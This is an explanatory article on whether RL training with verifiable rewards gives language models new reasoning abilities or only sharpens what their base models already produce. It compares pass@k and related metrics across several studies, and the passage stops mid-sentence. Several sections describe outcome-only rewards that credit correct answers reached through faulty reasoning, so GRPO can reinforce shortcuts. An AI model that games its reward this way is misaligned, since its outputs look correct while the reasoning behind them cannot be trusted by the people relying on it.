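# Whether sampling from base models recovers reinforcement-learning reasoning gains without losing diversity

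## Base models, reinforcement learning and how the two are compared

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. To make the model solve mathematics or programming problems reliably, they commonly add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a program marks the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. The gains can be very large. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 base model this way for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), average accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

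Researchers disagree about what RL training does to a model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models overtake their RL-trained versions once both get a hundred or more attempts per problem. This suggests that the base model could already produce the solutions and RL only made them more likely. If so, a better sampling method might match RL's gains without training, and might also keep the variety of answers that RL seems to reduce. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed a method that favours whole answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, and reported that it did both.

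### How a model produces an answer

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. A complete generated answer, reasoning included, is a trace. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

These products are tiny. Karan and Du found that traces from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model used throughout this literature, averaged 600 tokens. If every token in a trace of that length had probability 0.9, the whole trace would have a probability of about $3.5\times10^{-28}$. The model can still be right most of the time because an enormous number of differently worded traces end in the right answer. The total probability of all the correct traces for a problem, called the correct mass, is exactly the chance that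 a single sampled trace is correct.

The simplest way to generate text is to sample each token from the model's own probabilities, but developers usually alter those probabilities first. Temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\tau=0.5$, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three candidate tokens become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher temperature flattens the distribution.

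Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, instead keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With $p=0.8$, the same three candidates shrink to two, with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method because plain sampling from the models of the day drifted into incoherence. This happened because tens of thousands of poor tokens, though individually unlikely, together came up often.

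Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which is the limit of temperature sampling as $\tau$ approaches zero. It does not always find the most probable trace. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a trace with probability 0.3, although the trace through B has probability 0.4.

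### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Earlier RL for language models scored answers with a second neural network that imitated human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that network with a program that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, or runs unit tests on code.

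Most of the studies in this debate run RLVR with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this algorithm with a learned reward model in place of the marker. One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The current model generates a group of answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 answers per question and 32 questions per step.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
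3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, a score relative to the rest of the group: $A_i=\dfrac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$.
4. An optimiser changes the model's parameters so that tokens from answers with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens from answers with a negative one less so.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, it gets about 3.87. A right answer therefore has more weight in the training update when right answers are rare. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a trace that reaches the right number by bad reasoning is rewarded as much as one that reasons correctly.

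GRPO keeps each update small in two ways. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model generated the answer, and let $\rho'$ be $\rho$ clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. GRPO maximises the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\rho' A$, which removes the incentive to push a favoured token's ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ in one round. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, though some later work drops it.

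Under the advantage formula, when every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no signal, as *RePO* (2025) points out. This happens when a question is too easy or when the model never gets it right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a toy task that rewards a model only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started with a probability of about 3.5% of producing it, learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never did. With a denser reward that gave credit for coming close, RL could teach behaviour that the base model almost never showed, so the obstacle is the all-or-nothing reward rather than RL itself.

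### Counting solved problems

Accuracy on a single attempt, averaged over problems, is pass@1. To find out what a model can do with more attempts, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Nobody observes $p$ directly. The tempting shortcut is to sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and put $c/n$ in place of $p$, but this gives values that are too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used an unbiased estimator instead:

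$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of $k$-sized subsets of the $n$ answers that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, and $k=2$, three of the six pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$; the shortcut gives 0.44. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each of their curves. At that largest $k$, the estimator returns 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise, so one lucky answer can decide whether a problem counts as solved.

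Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. For example, on a benchmark of two problems, model A might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second, while model B solves them 30% and 2% of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| 64 | 50.0% | 86.3% |
| 256 | 50.0% | 99.7% |

B overtakes A at the seventh attempt. A is the better choice for someone who needs one answer, and B is the better choice for someone who has a reliable checker and can make many attempts. A model's coverage is the set of problems it solves at least once in a given number of attempts. At 256 attempts, B has wider coverage than A, even though B is much less reliable.

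Decoding settings also affect these numbers. Chen and colleagues (2021) found that the best temperature for one 679-million-parameter code model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples help when only one has to succeed. Yue and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for both base and RL models.

Formatting also complicates the comparison. Base models often fail to give their answers in the format an automatic checker requires, which is one reason *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a base model, evaluates by pass@k over many generations. Part of RL's advantage on a single attempt may come only from learning the required format.

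Four benchmarks carry most of the evidence:

- MATH-500 is a sample of 500 competition problems, in areas such as geometry and number theory, from the test set of the larger MATH collection.
- AIME is an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999; a year's set has 30 questions.
- HumanEval consists of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each.
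- GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most studies use its 198-question "Diamond" subset.

The benchmarks are not equally suited to large $k$. Passing a set of unit tests by luck is close to impossible. But on a four-option question, blind guessing succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so high coverage on GPQA means very little. AIME lies in between, because uniform random guessing would find the correct answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. AIME also has so few questions that each one accounts for more than three percentage points of the score.

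### Two hypotheses

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) labels the two prevailing views sharpening and discovery. On the sharpening view, RL shifts probability towards traces that are already likely under the base model. An early version of this view appears in *DeepSeekMath*, where RL improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k. The zero-advantage problem offers a mechanism for this, because RLVR cannot reward an answer that is never sampled. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also takes this view, concluding that training changes the distribution of outputs but leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors largely unchanged.

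According to the discovery view, RL gives a model new abilities. *DeepSeek-R1* describes self-checking and changes of strategy as emerging during training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes the model better at small sub-tasks it can already do, until it can chain them into solutions that were absent before.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for a solution to be "absent" from the base model. A language model gives almost every possible trace some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually produce almost any solution. A solution can therefore only be absent within a given number of attempts. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, the base model could already solve it, but would be very unlikely to do so in 256 attempts. Both views can also be true of the same training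 run. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number, so a fall in total pass@k does not show that it learned nothing.

As a middle case, suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 90%. The base model could already solve the problem within 256 attempts, so coverage has not grown. But the base model may give the correct traces a lower probability than its most likely wrong ones. RL uses a checker to identify the correct traces. A sampler that uses only the base model's probabilities lacks this information, and would favour the wrong traces even more strongly than the base model does.

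### Three claims about sampling

The idea that sampling can replace RL combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a sampler applied to the base model matches the RL model's pass@1, which can be tested by comparing benchmark scores and reporting the compute used. The second is that the sampler keeps the diversity that RL loses, and whether it does depends on how diversity is defined. The third is that the sampler's success shows that RL works by sharpening the base model's output distribution.

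Karan and Du argue for the claims about accuracy and diversity. They stop short of the explanatory claim, concluding that current sampling methods underuse base models. This caution is sensible because a sampler and an RL model can score the same without behaving the same way. If each solves 375 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, there could be as few as 250 problems that both solve.

### What counts as diversity

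A hundred answers to one quadratic equation can differ in wording even if all use factorisation. They can also differ in method, with some using factorisation and others the quadratic formula. If they differ in the final answer and the problem has only one correct answer, some are wrong. Coverage is the number of problems in the whole benchmark for which at least one answer is correct.

Studies measure diversity with different tools, and results from one do not carry over to another. Holtzman and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which scores how much generated texts overlap in wording. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* measures "discovery", the share of short token sequences that have not appeared before in training, though a familiar solution in new words would score well on that. Raising the temperature mostly increases this surface variety. *Smaller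 Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes it as adding noise independently at each token, and such noise has no particular tendency to produce a different plan.

Entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, is also not a reliable measure of coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL model until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, this meant raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9. The RL model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

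Pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers, because it depends on the model only through $p$, the total probability of a correct answer. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time with one memorised solution has the same pass@k as a model that does so with a thousand different ones. Karan and Du base their diversity claim mainly on pass@k curves, together with a plot showing that their sampler's answers are more spread out in likelihood than the RL model's. The curves are good evidence about coverage, but they do not show how many distinct methods the sampler's answers contain.

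## Counting the problems each model solves in many attempts

Yue and colleagues gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, and mostly used RL models that other groups had already released. Their study was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Task | Model before RL | RL-trained version | Benchmarks |
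|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base (7B, 14B, 32B), Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo models | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero-7B, DAPO-32B | AIME24 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | CodeR1-Zero | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench |
| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | the same model after RL on geometry problems | MathVista, MathVision |

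SimpleRL-Zoo trained its models with GRPO on the school word problems of GSM8K and the training set of MATH, with a reward for correct answers and none for format. Only the mathematics rows compare RL with a purely pretrained base model. The code and image models had instruction tuning or training on a stronger model's traces before RL, because RL straight after pretraining is less stable on those tasks.

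Yue and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem on the larger mathematics sets and 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They gave the base model the same prompt as the RL model, without the worked examples that researchers usually show base models. This worsens the base model's format problem, so if it still wins at large k, the result is harder to dismiss.

### The crossover

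On the mathematics benchmarks, the base models overtook their RL versions after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts per problem. DAPO-32B and Oat-Zero-7B, chosen for their strong AIME24 results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but ended up behind.

The code results look similar. After 832 training steps on 12,000 programming problems, CodeR1-Zero did better than its starting model on single attempts, but its curve flattened while the starting model's kept rising to k=128. The team found a similar pattern on image problems, after removing multiple-choice questions.

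The pattern is weaker in an experiment where Yue and colleagues did the training themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, with each of six RL algorithms separately. They tested the resulting models on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. The last row shows the GRPO run after three times as many steps.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
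|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

All six algorithms left the model slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at k=256, and three of them did so on Omni-MATH. Even this study's own data therefore do not support the claim that base models overtake their RL versions on every benchmark. The crossover does appear with longer training. Between step 150 and step 450, the GRPO model's single-attempt accuracy rose by about 3 points on Omni-MATH, while its pass@256 fell from roughly level with the base model to 5 points below it. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*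 (2026), this happens because training moves probability away from rare correct solutions on problems that the base model solves only occasionally.

Yue and colleagues also define a sampling efficiency gap, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the RL model's pass@1. They report gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points on the held-out problems, though the scores in the table imply a slightly wider range, from 41.0 for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax. Either way, the differences between algorithms are small compared with the gap itself. The gap roughly measures how much better than RL a perfect selector could do by picking the best of 256 base-model answers. Such a selector would have to know which answers are right, so the gap is an upper limit for any sampler. It doesn't show whether the base model's own probabilities could guide the choice.

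The temperature-matching test roughly doubled the RL model's entropy on AMC23, from 0.22 to 0.47, but recovered only a little of the lost coverage. This counts against the explanation that the RL model simply samples too narrowly. Generating 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped slightly, but the base model still had higher coverage.

The other possible explanation is that pass@k at large k cannot detect new abilities, for instance because every curve is close to its maximum. A comparison with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's traces, counts against this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and its curve stayed well above the base model's at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect wider coverage when it occurs. The comparison is uneven, however, because the distilled model learned from a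 much larger teacher that had itself been trained with RL.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

A curve shows how many problems a model solves but not which ones. On AIME24, Yue and colleagues list 23 problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved. Its RL version solved 19 of these and no others. In a subset of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the RL model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those and four others. The Minerva results are consistent with this pattern. After RL, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of zero.

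In later counts, the problems the RL model solves are not always a subset of those the base model solves. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after GRPO, with 256 attempts per problem on five mathematics benchmarks. On average, the RL model lost 6.3% of the problems (solved only before GRPO) and gained 5.4% (solved only after). It lost three problems and gained none on AIME25, and lost two and gained three on AIME24.

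Small differences like these are partly due to chance. If a model solves a problem on average once in 256 attempts, it will solve it at least once in 63% of batches of 256. Two batches from the same model would differ on that problem 46% of the time, with one including a solution and the other not. Gaining or losing a few such problems is therefore weak evidence about what training did, whether the difference favours the base model or the trained one.

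Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, used a comparison more favorable to RL. They counted every training question that a model solved at any point during RL, even if it later lost the ability to solve it. They compared this count with the number of questions solved by drawing equally many samples from the starting model. With both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, the count rose faster under RL at first, but sampling from the starting model eventually solved more questions.

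Allowing more attempts can also change the count. AceReason-Nemotron is an RL model that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its developers reported four AIME24 problems that it solved and the starting model failed to solve in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. They published a trace with correct reasoning for each. This shows that the starting model could solve all four problems, but a test with an ordinary number of attempts would have missed its solution to the fourth.

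Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their direct evidence for this is an analysis of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a trace of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

so a perplexity of 1.2 means that the model gave each token a probability of about 0.83 in the geometric mean. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random and drew 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RL version. They then computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The RL responses fell in the lower part of the range that the base model's own responses covered. From this the team inferred that the base model was highly likely to generate them.

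That inference fails because a trace can be very improbable even when its typical token is likely. Inverting the formula gives the trace's probability as $\text{PPL}^{-T}$. At a perplexity of 1.2, a 1,000-token trace has a probability of about $10^{-79}$, so the base model will effectively never produce it. But any particular trace the base model does produce is just as improbable. The chance of solving a problem depends on the correct mass, the total probability of all correct traces, which the perplexity of a few examples does not reveal.

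An average over 1,000 tokens can also hide the few that matter. Suppose a solution depends on five unusual tokens, and the base model gives each a probability of one in a thousand. Adding them to a trace raises its perplexity only from 1.2 to about 1.24, yet the base model would produce all five once in $10^{15}$ attempts. If RL had taught the model to produce them, the perplexity plot would hardly change.

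The analysis does support the narrower conclusion that, on the two problems, the RL model's answers resembled those to which the base model gives relatively high probability per token. Sharpening would produce this pattern, which gives some reason to look for good answers among the base model's likelier traces. Supporting the stronger claim that the base model can already solve the problems requires counting its solutions.

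On their project page, Yue and colleagues are more cautious. They do not claim that RL can never take a model beyond its base, and they say larger models and more data could change the result. They also argue that RL can use millions of samples to find a solution the base model reaches once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but is very unlikely to find one the base model reaches once in 10 billion. The coverage counts show that, for most of the problems they tested, the base model succeeds often enough for sampling to detect.

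### Guessing at large k

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a count of solved problems can include lucky guesses. The main example in *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) is a set of probability questions whose answers take only 30 different values. Guessing at random among the 30 would solve 98.7% of the questions with 128 attempts at each (k=128). The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 100% with 8,192 attempts.

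On AIME, uniform guessing would solve about 64% of the questions, or 19 out of 30, with the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues used. This is only a rough comparison, because language models do not guess uniformly, and in practice their answers vary less than uniform guesses would. Song and colleagues found that, even with a large number of samples, their models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per training question on average.

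*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, because beyond that a model gets too many chances to reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. But many of the crossovers happen at larger k, so this limit would hide them without showing whether they come from guessing.

Dragoi and colleagues also draw many samples per problem, but they require more than one success. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least $\tau$. It measures breadth when the threshold is low, by counting problems the model solves at least occasionally, and depth when the threshold is high, by counting those it solves reliably. In the earlier table, model A solved one problem 90% of the time and the other never, while model B solved them 30% and 2% of the time. At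 a threshold of 1%, B covers both problems and A covers one. At 20%, each covers one, and at 80%, A still covers one while B covers none.

The new measure and pass@k are closely related. For a single problem with success rate $p$,

$$1-(1-p)^k=\int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau.$$

Averaging over all problems, and writing $G(\tau)$ for Cover@τ, gives

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

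Pass@k is thus a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k=1 the weights are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. At k=128, half of it is on thresholds below 0.54%, or about one success in 185 attempts. As k approaches infinity, pass@k approaches the fraction of problems with a success rate above zero.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several RL algorithms and tested it on five kinds of generated mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. The starting model solved 14.9% of the problems at a threshold of 20% and 1.1% at a threshold of 80%. The GRPO model solved 22.7% and 12.0%. KL-Cov, an algorithm designed to prevent entropy collapse, did best with 33.6% and 23.3%. On the probability questions, the starting model had a large lead at thresholds below 1%, but its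 coverage dropped sharply once the threshold reached 2.5%. Guessing among a few dozen values could produce success rates that low.

Any Cover@τ threshold high enough to exclude lucky answers also excludes sound reasoning that the model rarely produces, which is what RL brings out according to the sharpening hypothesis. This limits what we can conclude from the measure. At thresholds of 20% and above, the results confirm that RL makes success more reliable, which both sides already accept. Cover@τ is more useful as a warning that a single success at large k shows little.

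### Checking the reasoning

Distinguishing lucky answers from sound reasoning requires reading the traces. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer. This measure uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a trace as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer are right.

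Wen and colleagues applied CoT-Pass@K to the base model Qwen2.5-32B and its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, with up to 1,024 attempts. There were too many traces to read by hand, so an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each one several times. They reported results under three rules, accepting a trace if any, most or all of the verdicts were favourable. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL model and overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the RL model stayed clearly ahead at every K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 questions, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC23, however, the base model soon found properly reasoned solutions too, and on Minerva RL brought no improvement.

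Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for final answers could improve reasoning. Let $c$ be the probability that a trace reasons correctly, $\alpha$ the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and $\beta$ the chance after faulty reasoning. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the reward, and a large group of answers, the average GRPO advantage is

$$\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for correct reasoning},\qquad \frac{-c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for faulty reasoning}.$$

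If $c=0.3$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, these come to about 1.0 and −0.43, so training favours correct reasoning even though the reasoning isn't graded. The argument depends on $\alpha$ being larger than $\beta$. If a shortcut gives the right answer more often than careful work does, the signs flip and GRPO reinforces the shortcut, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. In their training run, nearly all answers to the easier training questions were right after 180 steps, but a substantial share still contained faulty reasoning.

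The AIME result is the best evidence that guessing inflates the base model's coverage, but it depends on an imperfect judge. At large K, one mistaken approval is enough to count a problem as solved. If the judge passed 1% of faulty traces, a problem with 100 faulty traces that end in the right answer would have a 63% chance of being counted as solved. Such errors would mostly help the base model. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that on GSM8K, RL made traces more coherent from step to step without ensuring that the whole argument was valid, so a judge that mainly detects local slips could instead overrate the RL model. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand to guard against such errors, but they tested only one pair of models.

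Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some traces themselves, concentrating on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, where a correct answer is most likely to be luck. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one trace with correct reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL model did for 23 of 25. On AIME24, they first removed questions that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these only rarely, and it had a valid trace for five of the six that the team could judge. The RL model had a valid trace for four of six. On the image problems, each model had one for seven of eight.

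These checks show that many of the base model's rare successes are real. But five problems against four is not enough to show that the base model can solve more problems with proper reasoning. Wen and colleagues, who tested a larger model, found that the RL-trained model did so on AIME.

One way around the dispute is to use tasks with stricter checks. Yue and colleagues also found the crossover in code, where unit tests make it hard to pass by luck. Formal theorem proving gives stronger evidence, because a program verifies each step of a proof. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to further train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that had already learned from example proofs to write proofs in the Lean language. On 200 held-out theorems, training clearly improved results for 1 to 16 attempts, but at the largest budgets, up to 512 attempts, the trained model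 did worse than the starting model, which guessing cannot explain. He and colleagues improved performance at large budgets by giving extra reward to unlikely proofs, so the loss is not an unavoidable result of RL.

### Where the RL model stays ahead

Some RL models stay ahead of their base models at every number of attempts tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) suspected that the crossover reflected the field's focus on mathematics and code, which make up much of the pretraining data. They assembled Guru, a set of 92,000 training problems in six areas that include logic puzzles and questions about tables, and used it to train the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO.

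On AIME24, the 7B base model caught up with its Guru version at 64 attempts, much as in the earlier study, but the 32B base model never did. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who owns what, both Guru models stayed above their base models. Guru-7B levelled off at around 32 attempts, while Guru-32B kept improving. These puzzles had at least ten objects with five attributes each, so a model has almost no chance of guessing a full solution.

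Cheng and colleagues take the puzzle result as a sign that RL can teach new skills in areas that pretraining covered thinly. That is plausible, but the Guru models had trained on Zebra puzzles and had learned how to present the answers. Three other 7B models, trained from the same base with RL mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less on the puzzles, while Guru-7B scored 39%. Because the marking scheme gives partial credit, scores so close to zero suggest that many of their answers failed the format check. Formatting may also explain some of Guru's advantage over the base model, although a base model with many attempts should sometimes get the format right by chance.

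Model size alone does not explain the AIME24 result. DAPO-32B has the same base model as Guru-32B, but Yue and colleagues found that its curve crossed the base model's. The remaining possible explanations are the training data, the training recipe, the decoding settings and the range of k, since curves that have not met by the largest k measured may still meet at a larger one.

There are other exceptions. Wen and colleagues note that the developers of AceReason-Nemotron found an advantage over their starting model at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting gap on a recent version of LiveCodeBench. This gap is hard to attribute to guessing because LiveCodeBench is a code benchmark. *INFUSER* (2026) describes a training method that kept a model above Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics benchmarks at every k up to 128, though the curves crossed at k=4 on BBEH, a general reasoning benchmark. *Does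 RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a reversal of the usual pattern for agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps. In one category of tasks, the RL model solved 33% of problems on a single attempt and the base model solved 36%, but the RL model pulled ahead at k=64 because it could solve a few problems that the base model could not.

Decoding settings can also move a crossover. Cheng and colleagues normally sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.7, and found that raising either setting improved the RL model's pass@k at large k. Top-p has an especially direct effect on coverage, because the model can never produce a solution that needs a token that top-p discards.

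## What happens to solvable and unsolvable problems during RL training

Comparing coverage before and after training gives the number of problems gained and lost, but not when or why the changes happened. In their 2026 paper on overtraining, Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems through training and proposed an explanation for the losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 full passes (epochs) over about 7,500 MATH problems, generating eight answers per problem in each epoch. They then tested saved versions of the model with 256 attempts per problem.

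### The overtraining account

The benefit to pass@k of raising a problem's success rate $p$ slightly is the derivative,

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

For a single attempt, this equals 1 at every value of $p$, so a given increase in $p$ is worth the same wherever it starts. For 256 attempts, it is 256 when $p$ is 0, about 20 when $p$ is 1%, and about $4\times10^{-13}$ when $p$ is 12.5%.

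With eight answers per problem, the lowest success rate above zero that can be measured during training is one in eight. If that is the true rate, pass@256 is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. So once one of the eight answers is right, more training on the problem can make the model more reliable but can barely widen coverage. The observed rate is sometimes too high, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% and a pass@256 of only 23% is occasionally solved in eight attempts. But most problems with an observed success have true success rates high enough that coverage has almost nothing left to gain.

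Ordinary training spends most of its effort on such problems. Over the 20 epochs, problems with seven or eight right answers out of eight grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight. After the fifth epoch, the success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, while single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. The averages for Minerva and OlympiadBench show what happened to coverage:

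| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7 | 70.6 |

Coverage fell by almost five points over the last 15 epochs, while accuracy barely rose. But coverage had already fallen by about as much in the first five epochs, when accuracy was rising fast, so stopping early would have avoided only about half the loss.

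The derivative explains why most updates cannot help coverage, but not why they reduce it. Concentrating on one correct solution to a problem does not lower pass@k on that problem, so any reduction must come from the update's effect on other problems. Such an effect is possible because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

### Problems the base model never solved

Chen and colleagues checked whether the fall in total coverage hid any gains, using 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. In 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 711 at least once and never solved the other 265. After two epochs of ordinary RL, the model solved 70 of the 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

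A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails all 256 attempts. If its success rate on a problem is 1.2%, it will fail every attempt about 5% of the time. The base model would therefore solve some of the 265 problems with another 256 attempts, and its pass@k curve gives a rough estimate of how many. Doubling the attempts from 128 to 256 raised its score by 3.4 points on OlympiadBench and 4.3 points on Minerva. If the next doubling raised it slightly less, the base model would solve roughly 30 more problems. Training had gained 38 problems by the end, which is close to that estimate and so is weak evidence of lasting new ability. The 70 gained after two epochs are about twice as many as chance would produce, which suggests that some of the early gains were real.

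Chen and colleagues use an exact test for individual problems. Suppose a problem goes from no successes to $c$ successes, although its true success rate has not changed. The probability that all $c$ successes would fall in the second batch of 256 is

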